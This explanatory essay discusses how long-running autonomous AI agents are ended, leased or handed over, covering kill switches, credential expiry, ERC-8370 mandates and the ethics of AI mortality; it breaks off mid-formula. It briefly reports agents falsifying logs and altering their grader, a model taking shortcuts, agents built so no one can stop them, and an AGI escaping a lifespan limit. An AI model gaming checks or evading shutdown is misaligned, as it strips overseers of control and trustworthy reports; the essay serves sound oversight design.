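# Ending or handing over long-running autonomous AI agents: indefinite operation, fixed terms and staged release of control

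## What keeps a long-running agent going, and the three choices

A long-running AI agent is an AI system that keeps choosing and taking actions over days or longer, carrying its state from one session to the next. It may watch an inbox, maintain a piece of software or follow a field of research, and unlike a chatbot that stops after answering a question, it keeps working between conversations. It often has its own memory and its own accounts on other services, and sometimes its own money. Its work has no natural last step, so someone has to decide how it will end. That decision falls first to the creator, the person or organization that sets the agent up and gives it its purpose. The creator can let it run until someone stops it (indefinite operation), set a period after which it stops unless renewed (a fixed term), or hand control of it to others in stages (staged release).

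The creator is usually not the company that developed the underlying AI model. The operator is whoever currently runs the agent and can change or stop it. At first this is normally the creator, but it can later be someone else.

The software engineer Osmani (2026) separates three senses of "long-running" in *Long-running Agents*. The term can mean that an agent reasons through many dependent steps, that its process runs for hours or days, or that it accumulates memory and has an identity that outlives any single task. A coding job that takes thirty hours ends when the code works. Deciding how to end an agent is hardest when the agent has a lasting identity.

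### How long agents run now

Even an "always-on" agent is idle most of the time. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes the usual cycle: an event wakes the agent, which does some work, saves a record of what happened, and goes dormant again. Each stretch of work is called a run. It takes place inside a session, which is the transcript of messages and the agent's calls to outside tools. Cloudflare, which hosts such systems, treats an agent in its *Long-running agents* documentation as a lasting identity that computes only occasionally. It gives the example of 10,000 agents that are each active 1% of the time, of which about 100 are active at any moment.

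The length of a run and the life of an agent are therefore different quantities. Osmani cites runs of more than 30 hours of autonomous coding in Anthropic's internal tests in late 2025, and a run of a few days by an agent that built cosmology software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions, found that its coding agent Claude Code was working for longer without human input. The longest agent life Osmani gives is that of a copy of Anthropic's Claude that ran an office vending business for a month in Project Vend. Cloudflare designs for agents that last months. Nobody has a good census of agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documented 30 widely used agent products, started from the observation that it was unclear even who builds the most important agents and where people use them.

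Long-running agents became cheaper and more widely available in 2026. Anthropic says its newer models are better at judging what a user wants and when to check in, and that they cost much less. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, its Opus 5.5 model cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5, compared with 40% less on typical work. Large companies then put persistent agents into consumer products. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* compared OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark, which all run on their makers' own clouds and keep working after the user closes the app. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced on December 2, 2026 that ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide could have a Dot. Anyone with an ordinary subscription now faces a decision that used to belong to a few engineers. Idle agents have also become cheaper to keep. An unused rented server still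 produces a monthly bill, which gives its owner a regular reminder to switch it off. A dormant agent on Cloudflare's platform uses no computing, so a forgotten one may cost too little for anyone to notice.

### The parts of an agent

In a hypothetical case, a marine biologist sets up a small AI research assistant that reads new papers on seagrass and emails a bulletin to 400 subscribers every Friday.

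The bulletin agent's decisions come from a large language model of the kind behind ChatGPT. The biologist rents the model from its developer over the internet. It receives text and returns text, and it retains nothing from one call to the next. An ordinary program calls it in a loop. Osmani describes a bare version of such a program, the Ralph loop, which fits in a short script. It picks the next unfinished task, assembles a prompt from the task and any saved notes, calls the agent, runs checks on the result, writes down what happened, updates the task list and starts again. For the bulletin, the program fetches a list of new papers, the model picks which to open, the program retrieves them, the model drafts a summary, and the program checks that every link works before anything goes out.

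Since the model retains nothing, the agent's memory has to be kept outside it, in files or a database. The biologist's agent stores the papers it has covered, corrections from readers, and notes for future issues. It cannot reread everything each week, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and Osmani notes that its performance declines well before that limit. Cloudflare warns that an unmanaged three-month conversation will exceed the limit, and recommends that an agent work from a saved summary or a structured plan. The saved notes therefore shape what the agent does next, and by its fortieth issue the bulletin agent may behave rather differently from the one the biologist tested.

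A long-running agent also needs something to wake it. The bulletin agent wakes when a stored alarm goes off on Thursday night or when a subscriber emails. Anthropic advises sending all such events to a single durable list, because two events that call the agent directly can start competing runs, and a crash can lose an event.

To act on the world, the agent needs credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it into other services, such as a university library, a mailing service and the bulletin's website. Osmani recommends keeping these out of reach of the environment where code written by the model runs. The program and the memory need a host, which supplies the computers they run on. Somebody also has to pay for all this. At first the biologist's bank card covers everything, ideally with a spending cap, because according to Osmani an agent without one can spend a week's budget in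 an afternoon.

The agent may later pay its own way. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the condition. An agent funds itself when its expected revenue over some period, E[R], at least covers its operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The terms on the right are the costs of model calls, outside tools, hosting, transaction fees, and failed or repeated attempts. Suppose 30 readers each pay $2 a month, for a total of $60. If the five costs are $25, $12, $5, $3 and $5, the agent spends $50 and has $10 left.

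### Who can switch off which part

Each of these parts has its own switch, and different people hold them.

| Part | Who can normally switch it off | What then happens to the bulletin agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Its developer, by closing the account or retiring the model | It wakes on Thursday and gets no answer until someone connects another model |
| Calling program | The operator or the host | Nothing acts, though memory and credentials remain |
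| Memory | The operator, or whoever stores the data | It starts again from nothing and repeats old papers |
| Schedule or trigger | The operator | It misses Friday's issue, but a reader's email can still wake it |
| Credentials | The account holder, or the platform that issued them | It writes a bulletin that it cannot send |
| Host | The hosting company | It stops, and needs a backup to restart elsewhere |
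| Money | The payer or the payment provider | It runs until credit is gone and suppliers suspend service |

Some of these switches stop the whole agent, and others remove a single ability. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its store in September 2026, citing security, privacy and transparency concerns. Muse lost the ability to shop there, but Amazon had no control over Muse's memory, its virtual machine or its dealings with other sites.

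An agent can also be independent in one respect and wholly dependent in another. Qu and colleagues consider an agent that holds its earnings in a cryptocurrency wallet. Whoever has the wallet's keys controls the funds, and no bank or company can disable the wallet. But if the agent runs on one machine under one account, the host can shut it down regardless of its balance. The bulletin agent is in that position. With its $10 surplus, it no longer needs the biologist's card, but the hosting company could still shut it down at any time.

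Suppose the biologist instead moves the agent to a computer in the lab and runs an open-weight model, one whose files anyone may download. Then no model developer or cloud company can stop the agent, but the mailing service can still close its account, and anyone in the lab can unplug the computer. Qu and colleagues reserve the name "self-sovereign agent" for a system that pays for its own operation and can also copy itself across different hosts, so that no single party can easily stop it. They regard such agents as a near-term possibility.

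Most agents today are far from that. Qu and colleagues note that the human sponsor usually supplies an agent's accounts, computing and means of payment, and that shutting down the process or revoking the credentials is enough to end the agent. Formal rules add less to this practical control than one might expect. *The Law of Stop* (2026) sorts laws, standards and company policies by who may order a halt and what must halt. The risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST calls for mechanisms to deactivate a misbehaving system, but gives no outside authority the power to use them. *The Law of Stop* finds no binding provision for a halt in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework or in the commitments that AI companies made at Seoul in 2024.

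### Ending a session, an agent or a model

"Shutting down an AI" can mean three things that differ greatly in their consequences.

Ending a session is routine. Cloudflare's platform clears an idle agent out of working memory after roughly 70 to 140 seconds, and a crash or a software update can do the same at any moment. Unsaved work is lost, but the saved state and stored alarms survive, and the next event starts the agent again. Killing the bulletin agent's process on Wednesday therefore doesn't end the agent, and it will still send a new issue on Friday.

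Ending the agent means removing whatever would let it resume. The biologist has to cancel the alarm, disable the other triggers, revoke the keys and decide whether to delete or archive the memory. The central part of this is called deprovisioning, which means permanently removing an agent's identity, credentials and permissions, beyond stopping its current session. None of this changes the model, which continues to serve the developer's other customers. If the biologist archives the memory, someone could later attach it to new credentials and start the agent again.

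When a developer retires a model, every agent that calls it loses its source of decisions, whether or not the agent's creator wanted it to stop. The agent can continue if engineers switch it to another model. Osmani describes a design, which Anthropic uses in its hosted service, that separates the model and its loop, the tools, and the event log so that engineers can replace each independently. The bulletin agent could keep its name, notes and subscriber list under a successor model, though its conduct might change. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, found that one of OpenAI's GPT models suited extended autonomous work better than Anthropic's Opus, which tended to stop early and take shortcuts.

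### The three choices

Indefinite operation means running with no end date, until someone stops the agent or its resources run out. The creator may still keep every switch in the table. *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (Slashdot, 2026), which summarised a report in Wired, describes a mode that OpenAI was testing in August 2026 for its coding agent Codex. In this mode, the agent would create follow-up tasks for itself and keep working until a user explicitly "put it to sleep". Indefinite operation is also the default when a creator makes no decision, because a recurring alarm such as "every Thursday" has no end date.

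A fixed term is a period set in advance, after which the agent stops unless someone renews it. An agent built to last "for the duration of the project", like the project manager in Cloudflare's worked example, does not quite have a fixed term, because projects overrun and nobody has set an end date. The biologist could write an end date into the agent's instructions, but then stopping depends on the agent following them. Setting the agent's credentials to expire on that date would cut off its access even if it ignored the instructions.

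In a staged release, the creator gives up control of an agent in steps, each with its own condition. The biologist might let a university library choose the topics after 20 issues without a serious error, then hand over the hosting account and the keys after a year in which subscriptions cover the costs. Control could pass to another person, an institution, a group of subscribers or, at the extreme, the agent alone. Release differs from autonomy, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines as the extent to which designers intend an agent to operate without its user's involvement. An agent that publishes for months with no one approving its work has a great deal of autonomy, but its creator has not released any control if they can still stop it within a minute.

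These arrangements can be combined, and one may be labelled as another. A 90-day term that renews automatically is in effect indefinite operation, because the agent keeps running if everyone forgets about it. If the term lapses unless a person renews it, the agent stops by default, but people can still extend its run by renewing out of habit. If a creator renews with probability p each time, independently of earlier decisions, the agent runs for 1/(1 − p) terms on average. At p = 0.95, that is 20 terms of 90 days, or nearly five years.

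A release can also be temporary. The biologist might hand the bulletin agent to the library for two years, with control returning on a set date. Taking back control is called recall, and it requires more than a date. If the library by then holds the hosting account, the web address and the only copy of the keys, the biologist has a claim against the library under the agreement but no way to stop the agent.

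## The case for running without an end date

Indefinite operation is the default for an agent like the biologist's, but some people would choose it deliberately. They argue that every ending loses useful knowledge and relationships, and that nobody can safely build on an agent whose creator may withdraw it. There is also a moral argument that a built-in death would wrong an agent with interests of its own.

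### What an ending throws away

By its hundredth issue, the bulletin agent's notes might record which journals often issue corrections, which readers work on which coasts, and which kinds of summary drew complaints. A replacement that starts without these notes will repeat old mistakes. Replacing the agent also loses things that its files don't contain. Subscribers recognize its address, the university library has approved its credentials, and a few researchers regularly send it drafts. If the agent ended every 90 days and its replacement needed a month to rebuild all this, an inexperienced agent would run the bulletin a third of the time.

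Some results also take months to appear. *OpenLife* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents run for months. Around day 79, an agent that had named itself sami gathered its essays into a short book and put it up for sale. On day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5, the first money any of the agents had earned outside tasks the researchers set. The sum is very small, but a 60-day term would have ended sami's run before it made the book.

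Duties that continue indefinitely give a clearer reason to avoid an end date. For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed thirteen people who had worked on agents designed to run beyond any one person's control. "People come and go, but an agent can keep executing the policy," one app creator told them. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) presents a design for wills carried out by an AI agent, which starts work after the person who wrote the will dies and never has to stop. In the research prototype, people draft and rehearse these wills but don't activate them. One participant wanted an agent to maintain their social media photos forever. Another wanted an agent to greet their grandchildren every year at Qingming, the Chinese festival for honouring ancestors. Neither duty has a natural end date, and the digital memorials that companies now sell stop when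 a server bill goes unpaid.

People also become attached to agents, but this is weak support for running them indefinitely. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) quotes a user who felt negligent for having created a companion whose existence depended on their conversations. But the paper counts the lack of a natural endpoint among the harms of these products, since users may want a relationship to continue and yet, on reflection, wish to avoid the effects of one that never ends.

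Defenders of indefinite operation can fairly argue that a long life does not in itself make an agent dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats persistence as one dimension of risk among several, because a long-running process can be tightly constrained and a brief action can have lasting consequences. A bulletin agent that can send only one email a week is probably safer in its tenth year than a trading agent with a large budget is in its first hour, even given the evidence that agents' conduct can drift.

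Much of the loss is avoidable, though. The biologist can end the agent and give its notes, subscriber list and web address to a successor, which starts with most of what its predecessor had stored. Permissions and other people's trust are harder to pass on, and the library may want to vet the successor from scratch. This difficulty sometimes justifies running an agent indefinitely, but for most agents it is a reason to plan the handover well.

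### Agents that nobody can withdraw

Suppose a coastal charity begins to plan its fieldwork around the bulletin. The charity then depends on the biologist, who could close the bulletin, change how the agent selects papers, or sell the bulletin to a dredging company. The biologist can promise not to, but the charity has to trust that promise. Some programmers have tried to remove the need for trust by deploying software that even they cannot withdraw.

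The usual example of software with no end date is the smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain, where many independent computers check that it runs exactly as written. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), stopping one such program, The DAO, in 2016 required a disputed change to the rules of the entire network. Large AI models can't practically run on a blockchain, so developers put the agent in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The agent generates its own cryptographic keys there, and only the agent has them, so nobody else can spend its money or sign in its place. The processor also issues a proof of which code is running.

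Hu and colleagues found that trust was the main motive for building agents this way. One developer asked how people who deposit money with an agent can know that nobody will hijack it, and saw sealed hardware as the only solution. Another said that investors feel safer when the agent holds the keys, because a human holder might suddenly sell everything. The interviewees were mostly industry developers and founders, so the study is better evidence of what attracts builders than of how well the technique protects anyone. Creators can also have a commercial reason. Qu and colleagues point out that platforms cause many of a deployed agent's risks by suspending its account, limiting its access or changing their policies, so an agent that doesn't depend on any single platform may earn more over its life.

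If creators cannot alter an agent, they also cannot repair it. Unlike a smart contract, which follows fixed rules, a language model makes surprising mistakes, and strangers can mislead it. In Spore.fun, an experiment with agents that hold their own wallets, adversaries flooded an agent's Twitter feed with messages about "Betty's token" until it acted on the belief that it owned the token. Sealing the processor did not prevent this, because the false messages arrived through the agent's ordinary inputs. Hu and colleagues call this a dilemma, because adding a kill switch restores the human control that sealing removed, but without one nobody can stop an agent that misbehaves.

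Spore.fun's developers settled on a rule that the server stops running an agent if its market value falls for two weeks. This gives up less than it might seem to, because people who rely on an agent mainly fear that its creator could withdraw it arbitrarily. The charity could plan around a known rule, or around an agent that its creator cannot interfere with for five years. During those five years, it would have the same assurance as it would from an agent locked forever. Reliability is a strong argument against arbitrary withdrawal, but it supports running an agent indefinitely only where the duty has no end date.

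Even then, it may be a mistake to put an agent beyond correction. In Hu and Long's design, no relative, court or platform could rewrite the will once the agent was active, and only a procedure the person had agreed to before death, such as a vote of descendants, could end the agent's operation. Hu and Long acknowledge the drawback. Kafka asked Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, and readers have *The Trial* because Brod refused, whereas a faithful agent would have burned them. Similarly, the common law limits how long a trust can last because of the fear that the dead would govern the living indefinitely.

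Irrevocable software is also useful to people who have good reason to distrust each other. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) describes how a contract could automatically pay a bounty for a cyberattack, so that the attacker need not trust whoever offered it. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, a 2026 newsletter essay, nevertheless favours tolerating self-sovereign agents that obey the law, arguing that a total ban would push the lawful ones towards crime. Its author has met people who intend to release such agents deliberately, thinks their arrival is inevitable, and sees running costs as the main natural limit on their numbers. The essay gives a reason to tolerate agents that have no end date but little reason to create one, and it allows that deliberate release may one day count as a crime.

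Few agents have been as independent as their builders hoped. One game developer told Hu and colleagues that most would collapse if someone cut off their data feeds or access to a model.

### Whether a built-in death harms the agent

The fullest moral argument is in Gibson's (2023) *Synthesizing Methuselah*, an article in the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics*. Gibson, a bioethicist, considers a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here a conscious artificial mind comparable to a human one. Gibson assumes that this mind is new, rather than a copy of somebody's brain, and that it matters morally as much as a person does. It would not age, but an accident or a power failure could still end it. Gibson asks whether its designers would do wrong if they added code that shut it down irreversibly at a set age or after a set number of operations.

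Any answer has to deal with the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Some choices made before a person exists determine who will exist, and so make nobody worse off. Parents who select a deaf embryo over a hearing one have not harmed the deaf child, who would otherwise never have lived, but parents who alter an embryo so that the child will be deaf arguably have. Gibson compares built-in ageing to altering an embryo, because the designers change one trait of a finished mind before switching it on. If the change is so great that it produces a different being, Gibson falls back on the ethicist Julian Savulescu's principle that people choosing among possible children should pick the one they expect to have the best life.

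Gibson argues that life is generally better than death for a being that matters, so postponing death is good and hastening it is bad. On this view, it would be wrong to alter an embryo so that a child lived to 40 instead of 80. Gibson thinks that limiting an AGI's lifespan is worse, because a human being would die anyway, whereas the designers would be imposing death by ageing on something that didn't face it.

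The case for running an agent indefinitely assumes that endless life is worth having, which several philosophers have doubted. Viktor Frankl argued that death gives life its meaning, because people who lived forever could put off every action forever. Gibson replies that software has no tendency to procrastinate unless someone builds one in. Even an ageless being would face deadlines, since the people and opportunities around it would not last.

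Bernard Williams thought immortality would become intolerably boring. His example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a play who uses a potion to stay alive for centuries and runs out of reasons to continue. Gibson answers that an AGI might be incapable of boredom, or might always find something new in the physical world or in virtual ones. But an AGI would probably remember every performance of *Hamlet*, whereas a person who has forgotten the play can enjoy it afresh. Deleting the AGI's memories might damage it. If it did tire of existence, it could end its own life or ask for help in doing so.

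Gibson next considers whether AGIs should all be ageless, all be mortal, or be a mixture. If all are ageless, their numbers keep growing, and so does their demand for electricity and materials. If all are mortal, somebody has to choose when each one dies, and may choose a date that suits humans, such as when it becomes obsolete. A mixture looks worst to Gibson, because before any of the AGIs had done anything, designers would decide which ones were mortal, perhaps based on what customers would pay, and the mortal ones might well resent it.

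The article's best argument for mortality is that an AGI that seized power might rule indefinitely, whereas human tyrants eventually die. Gibson accepts that a built-in death would be one more safeguard, though an imperfect one, since the AGI might delete the limit, copy itself or build an ageless successor. A built-in death would also end the life of a morally perfect AGI. Gibson concludes that prudence may call for mortality but does not justify the harm to the AGI, because the reasons for mortality mostly concern human benefit.

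That conclusion conflates two kinds of human benefit. Saving money is a poor reason to shorten a life, but protecting other people from a grave threat can justify severe restrictions on someone who matters as much as they do. Gibson would do better to stress how little protection the limit provides. It helps only if the AGI can take over a society but cannot edit its own code, and even then people may wait decades for relief.

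All of this also depends on moral status, which the article assumes and which nobody has shown any present agent to have. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) discuss criteria for treating an AI as a person, including reasoning, autonomy, a lasting identity and perhaps sentience, and judge that current language models do not meet them. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on being a living organism and is unlikely to arise in AI along current trajectories. Others disagree with Seth, and future systems may differ. For now, the biologist has no good evidence that an end date would harm the bulletin agent.

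### The duty to keep supplying it

If an agent had moral worth, someone would have to keep it running. Gibson argued in an earlier commentary, *An Immortal Ghost in the Machine?* (2023), that people around a conscious machine would owe it power and software updates, much as they owe food to a starving person. Duties to a human fade because humans die, but if the machine never ages, the obligation "could be equally ageless".

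One reason a creator might give an agent a fixed lifespan is that the obligations to it would end on a known date, instead of passing to heirs and institutions that never agreed to take them on. The creator would still have the agent's help during its working life. Another option is never to create such a being, and *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a study of expert forecasts, lists the wish to avoid obligations among the reasons people may decide against it.

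A finite fund could pay for an agent indefinitely. The bulletin agent costs $50 a month, or $600 a year, which a fund earning 3% a year above inflation could cover from a starting sum of $600 / 0.03 = $20,000. Hu and Long use the same principle, and cap their agent's spending at what its endowment earns. If the income falls, the agent cuts back in steps, first to memorial duties, then to minimal upkeep of its archive and finally to dormancy, from which new donations can revive it. But markets can fail, and somebody still has to replace hardware and move the software, so an endowment reduces the duty of upkeep but doesn't remove it.

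The burden of a duty is not normally a reason to kill the one to whom we owe it. Alexander and Simon note that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel also rejects the idea that a created being owes its existence to its creator, who may therefore end it at will. The argument from burden is stronger before the agent exists. A creator who can afford only ten years may be choosing between a ten-year agent and no agent. The limit would then deprive nobody of a longer life, because the ageless version was never available, and Gibson's comparison with an altered embryo would no longer fit. But limiting support to ten years differs from writing a shutdown into the code, because an agent whose support ran out could look for another sponsor or pay its own running costs.

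### Whether a pause is an ending

A creator who does not want to run an agent forever, or to destroy it, can switch it off and keep the files. Alexander and Simon think keeping the files makes a fundamental difference. They ask how US law might treat future AI systems that qualified as persons, and propose that such systems would have a right to continued existence, including a persistent state, a single identity and protection from permanent deletion. They mention that this right might also include a right to energy, but do not endorse the idea.

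They argue that pausing a system violates none of the protections they endorse, as long as its state and weights (the numbers that make up the model) are preserved. A pause restricts the system's liberty, but the law already does this to people in quarantine, subject to due process. A pause may even be milder, because a person in quarantine experiences the detention and loses that part of their life, while a suspended program can resume where it stopped. They add that a computer already pauses briefly between processing cycles, so switching it off is just a longer pause. The bulletin agent is already dormant for most of the week.

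Whether an agent has ended also depends on what counts as the agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes giving AI systems a legal identity through a kind of corporation, and defines survival as the survival of that corporation. Under that definition, shutting down one running copy of Claude would not end the entity. The records of *OpenLife* suggest another answer. Each time sami woke, it had no memory of its own and worked out who it was from its predecessor's diary. After the researchers lengthened the gap between wakings, it rewrote its self-description to open by greeting "the next self who wakes up". The researchers do not take this as proof of a stable identity, but if there is a continuing sami, it seems to depend more on the diary than on any process that keeps running.

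Archiving an agent may not be the same as pausing it. The biologist can store the agent's notes but not the weights of a rented model. Some developers have promised to keep retired models available, but if this one is not, the agent can only resume from its notes on a different model. Someone must also be willing and able to reopen the archive, so storage may in practice be permanent if there is no review date, no money and no one responsible.

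Gibson objects to irreversible shutdown, so the objection would mostly not apply to a fixed term that ended with the agent in a well-kept archive. But the people who rely on the agent would be no better off. While it is in storage, the 400 subscribers get no Friday bulletin, and the charity has to plan its fieldwork some other way.

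## The case for a fixed end date

Suppose the biologist started the bulletin to support a three-year seagrass survey, and moved to another job when the survey ended. The alarm still goes off every Thursday, and the agent still reads papers, writes to 400 people and holds a key to the university library. An agent "stores the instruction, not the purpose", as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues put it in *Who Can Say No?* (2026). Nothing in "summarize new papers every week" indicates that the reason for the summaries has gone. The biologist could write the reason into the instructions, but then the agent would be judging whether its own work should continue. Defenders of fixed terms would rather leave that judgement to a person, so they want an agent's authority to lapse unless a named person renews it.

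### Agents that nobody has retired

An orphaned agent is one that still runs although nobody is responsible for it. The best-known figures on orphaned agents come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a survey of 418 IT and security professionals. In the previous year, 82% had found agents in their organization that they hadn't known about, 41% more than once. Most said their organizations documented what agents were for (59%) and reviewed their permissions (68%), but only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% were highly confident that they retired them fully.

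The Cloud Security Alliance discloses that Token Security, which sells tools for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the figures but advise treating them as rough. The 82% is also easy to misread, because an agent unknown to the security team may have a conscientious owner in another department. The gap between 59% and 21% is more informative, because the same people answered both questions and a general tendency to overstate problems would have lowered both figures. The gap suggests that organizations take more care over starting agents than over ending them.

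### Registers and leases

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register of agents. Each agent has a named owner, who describes its purpose in one line. The agent gets only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and it stops on a set date unless someone has renewed it. A separate monitoring system records what the agent did. The agent may not write this record itself, because in July 2026 agents under evaluation at OpenAI altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs.

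The proposal borrows from much older rules. A power of attorney gives someone written, limited control over another person's affairs, which that person can revoke. A sunset clause makes a law lapse unless legislators renew it, as with some surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. A train stops if the driver lets go of the dead man's handle. Rosenbacke and colleagues say these are illustrations, not evidence that the same rules would work for AI. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea.

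Cyber Daily's *Op-Ed*, a 2026 article addressed to Australian companies, calls a similar arrangement an "authority lease". The lease contains five things:

- a human owner who is accountable for the agent's behaviour
- a narrow purpose in ordinary language
- the systems, data and actions open to the agent
- a fixed date for expiry or review
- the evidence that the owner must produce to renew it, such as error rates, security alerts and how often people had to intervene

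The article's main argument is that people get used to an automated process and stop noticing it after it has worked for a few weeks. A pilot project takes on more serious work, and new staff inherit systems they didn't design. In an ordinary access review, reviewers ask whether anyone can justify an existing permission, and the permission usually stays. Under a lease, it expires unless someone decides to renew it.

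A fixed end date is only useful if it can be enforced. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a digital credential, signed by the owner, that names one agent, lists its permissions and expires at a set time. The owner can also revoke it earlier. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends granting access to sensitive systems only for the duration of a task. With either method, access can end without the agent's cooperation.

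### Renewal as a yes or no

A lease is weaker when its renewal date can be chosen freely, because each renewal can be longer than the last. The most careful discussion of this problem concerns *ERC-8370*, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain that a developer proposed on a public forum in 2026. The standard covers agents that hold money and create copies of themselves, and it gives each agent a mandate with a spending cap, a list of permitted payees and an expiry date. A copy, or "child", inherits the mandate, and its limits can be tighter but not looser.

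The developer wanted limits that could never be loosened, and a function for renewing a lease would have been the first exception. The suggested solution is to fix the length of a period and the number of periods when the agent is created, which also fixes the absolute end. Each renewal advances the expiry date by exactly one period and never past that end. The developer compares this to paying monthly rent on a three-year lease, where the tenant can leave early but cannot stay for a fourth year.

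With an absolute end date, the human guardian who handles renewals can only approve or refuse the next period. Good performance doesn't extend an agent's life. If the work must continue past that date, somebody has to create a new agent with a new mandate, which leaves a visible, dated record of the decision.

The developer presented this as a tentative preference and asked for objections. Some deployments might need a ceiling that people can revise. Even a yes-or-no decision might give the guardian too much discretion, in which case expiry should be final. There might also be a loophole when the terms of parent and child agents end on different dates. *A map of the agent-mandate ERCs* (2026), by the same developer, partly addresses this last objection. It reports a rule that an agent's effective expiry is the earliest date in its chain of ancestors. The software also lagged behind the proposal,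 because the contract already running stored a setting that required a lease but never read it, so the requirement had no effect.

An agent's end date must also be outside the agent's control, because an agent that can choose or edit the date isn't really bound by it. The forum participants found a similar problem with a related safeguard, in which an outside reviewer signs an approval before an agent spends money. One participant suggested that each approval carry an expiry date, but the reviewer could always choose a date too far ahead to be a useful limit. *ERC-8370* describes a revised design in which the contract itself records the time when it authorizes the reviewer's signing key, and every approval tied to that record fails seven days later.

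### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The idea of giving a powerful AI a fixed term is older than today's agents. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed a system somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would prevent dangerous uses of technology while humanity worked out how to build something better. One of its built-in goals would be to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary.

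Goertzel chose a temporary system because a permanent or very long constraint on new technology seemed undesirable. Critics asked why such a system would keep its original goals instead of making itself a dictator. He replied that greed for power is a feature of human psychology, and that a system designed to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to change them. Others asked what would happen if the designers specified the goals badly. Goertzel admitted that this problem had no perfect solution, and proposed also giving the system the goal of being open to people's suggestions that it had misread its purpose.

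This is a weak term by the standard of the Ethereum discussion, because only the nanny itself could enforce it. Nobody else would be strong enough to make it leave. The plan also ends in a handover to a more powerful AI, and Goertzel says that what happens after that is unknown. The bulletin agent's term is far easier to enforce, because a library and a mailing service can refuse its keys.

### A lease for the bulletin agent

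Combining the authority lease with the fixed periods of *ERC-8370* might produce the following terms.

| Item | Entry for the bulletin agent |
|---|---|
| Owner | The marine biologist, by name |
| Purpose | Tell seagrass researchers each week about new papers |
| Access | Read the university library, send one mailing a week, edit the bulletin's website |
| Period | 30 days, starting January 1, 2027 |
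| Number of periods | 12, so the absolute end is December 27, 2027 |
| Evidence for renewal | Issues sent, readers' corrections, times the biologist stepped in, changes to the model, tools or notes |

The agent's keys expire on January 31. Five days earlier, the biologist receives the four questions that Cyber Daily recommends. Is the original purpose still valid? Does the agent need every permission it has? When did people have to intervene, or were there any exceptions? What would happen if the agent made a mistake tomorrow? The biologist notices that the agent needed to edit old web pages only while setting up the site, removes that permission and renews the rest.

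In June the biologist changes jobs, and the questions go to a dead email address. The keys expire on June 30. On Thursday, July 1, the alarm starts the agent as usual, but the library and the mailing service reject its keys. Subscribers miss an issue, and some of them write to the university to ask why. Without the expiry date, the agent would have kept publishing, perhaps for years.

Even if the biologist had stayed and approved every renewal, the agent would have stopped on December 27. Any helper it had created, perhaps to translate the bulletin into Spanish, would have lost its authority by that date.

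### What a term does to the risk

Suppose an agent has a constant 0.1% chance each day of a serious failure, independent of what happened before. The chance of at least one failure in n days is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

The chance of failure is about 3% for 30 days and 31% for 365 days. The second figure is higher because it covers a year of work rather than a month. If the owner renews a 30-day lease until it has run for twelve periods, the agent works for 360 days and the chance of failure is about 30%, so splitting the year into shorter terms hardly reduces the risk.

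Refusing renewals at random reduces risk mostly by making agents work for less time. If the owner refused one renewal in five at random, the chance of a failure within the twelve periods would fall to about 13%, but the average agent would work for only about 140 days. Refusals are more useful when the owner chooses agents that have become faulty or that nobody needs.

Checks at renewal matter most for faults that persist. Suppose the bulletin agent saves a false note about a journal and repeats the error in every issue. If monthly reviews always catch such errors, one that begins at a random time will last about 15 days on average. With one yearly review, it will last about six months. If each monthly review catches only half of such errors, the average is 45 days. The term limits how long the damage continues, though it doesn't prevent the first mistake.

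A fixed term can also reduce failures if agents get worse with age, because the agent can be reset at each renewal. Suppose the daily chance of failure starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points every 30 days. Over twelve 30-day terms without resets, the chance of at least one failure is about 90%. Restoring the agent to its original state at each renewal would reduce that to about 30%. If the agent instead improves with experience, resets would make it less safe.

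A check must be one that the agent can fail. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes a small trial in which six agents answered five prompts each and had to reach set scores before going into service. Four went into service. The other two were held back because they scored 0.22 for helpfulness in longer conversations, against a pass mark of 0.70. They did not fail on single questions, so the outcome depended heavily on what was tested. The system also flags any agent that has gone more than seven days without an evaluation, but the trial only simulated removing an agent already in service.

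An end date alone will miss changes between reviews. If a developer retires the agent's model on the third day of a 30-day lease and someone connects another, an untested combination may run for 27 days. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose that the user list in advance the kinds of change the agent's permission allows, and that the permission be suspended when any other kind occurs. If a new model, tool, sub-agent or stage of the task falls outside the list, the agent has to stop before its next protected action.

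They add a ceiling, B, on the effects that the agent may have. If the system proposes authority P_prop at some moment, the agent receives only the part inside the ceiling:

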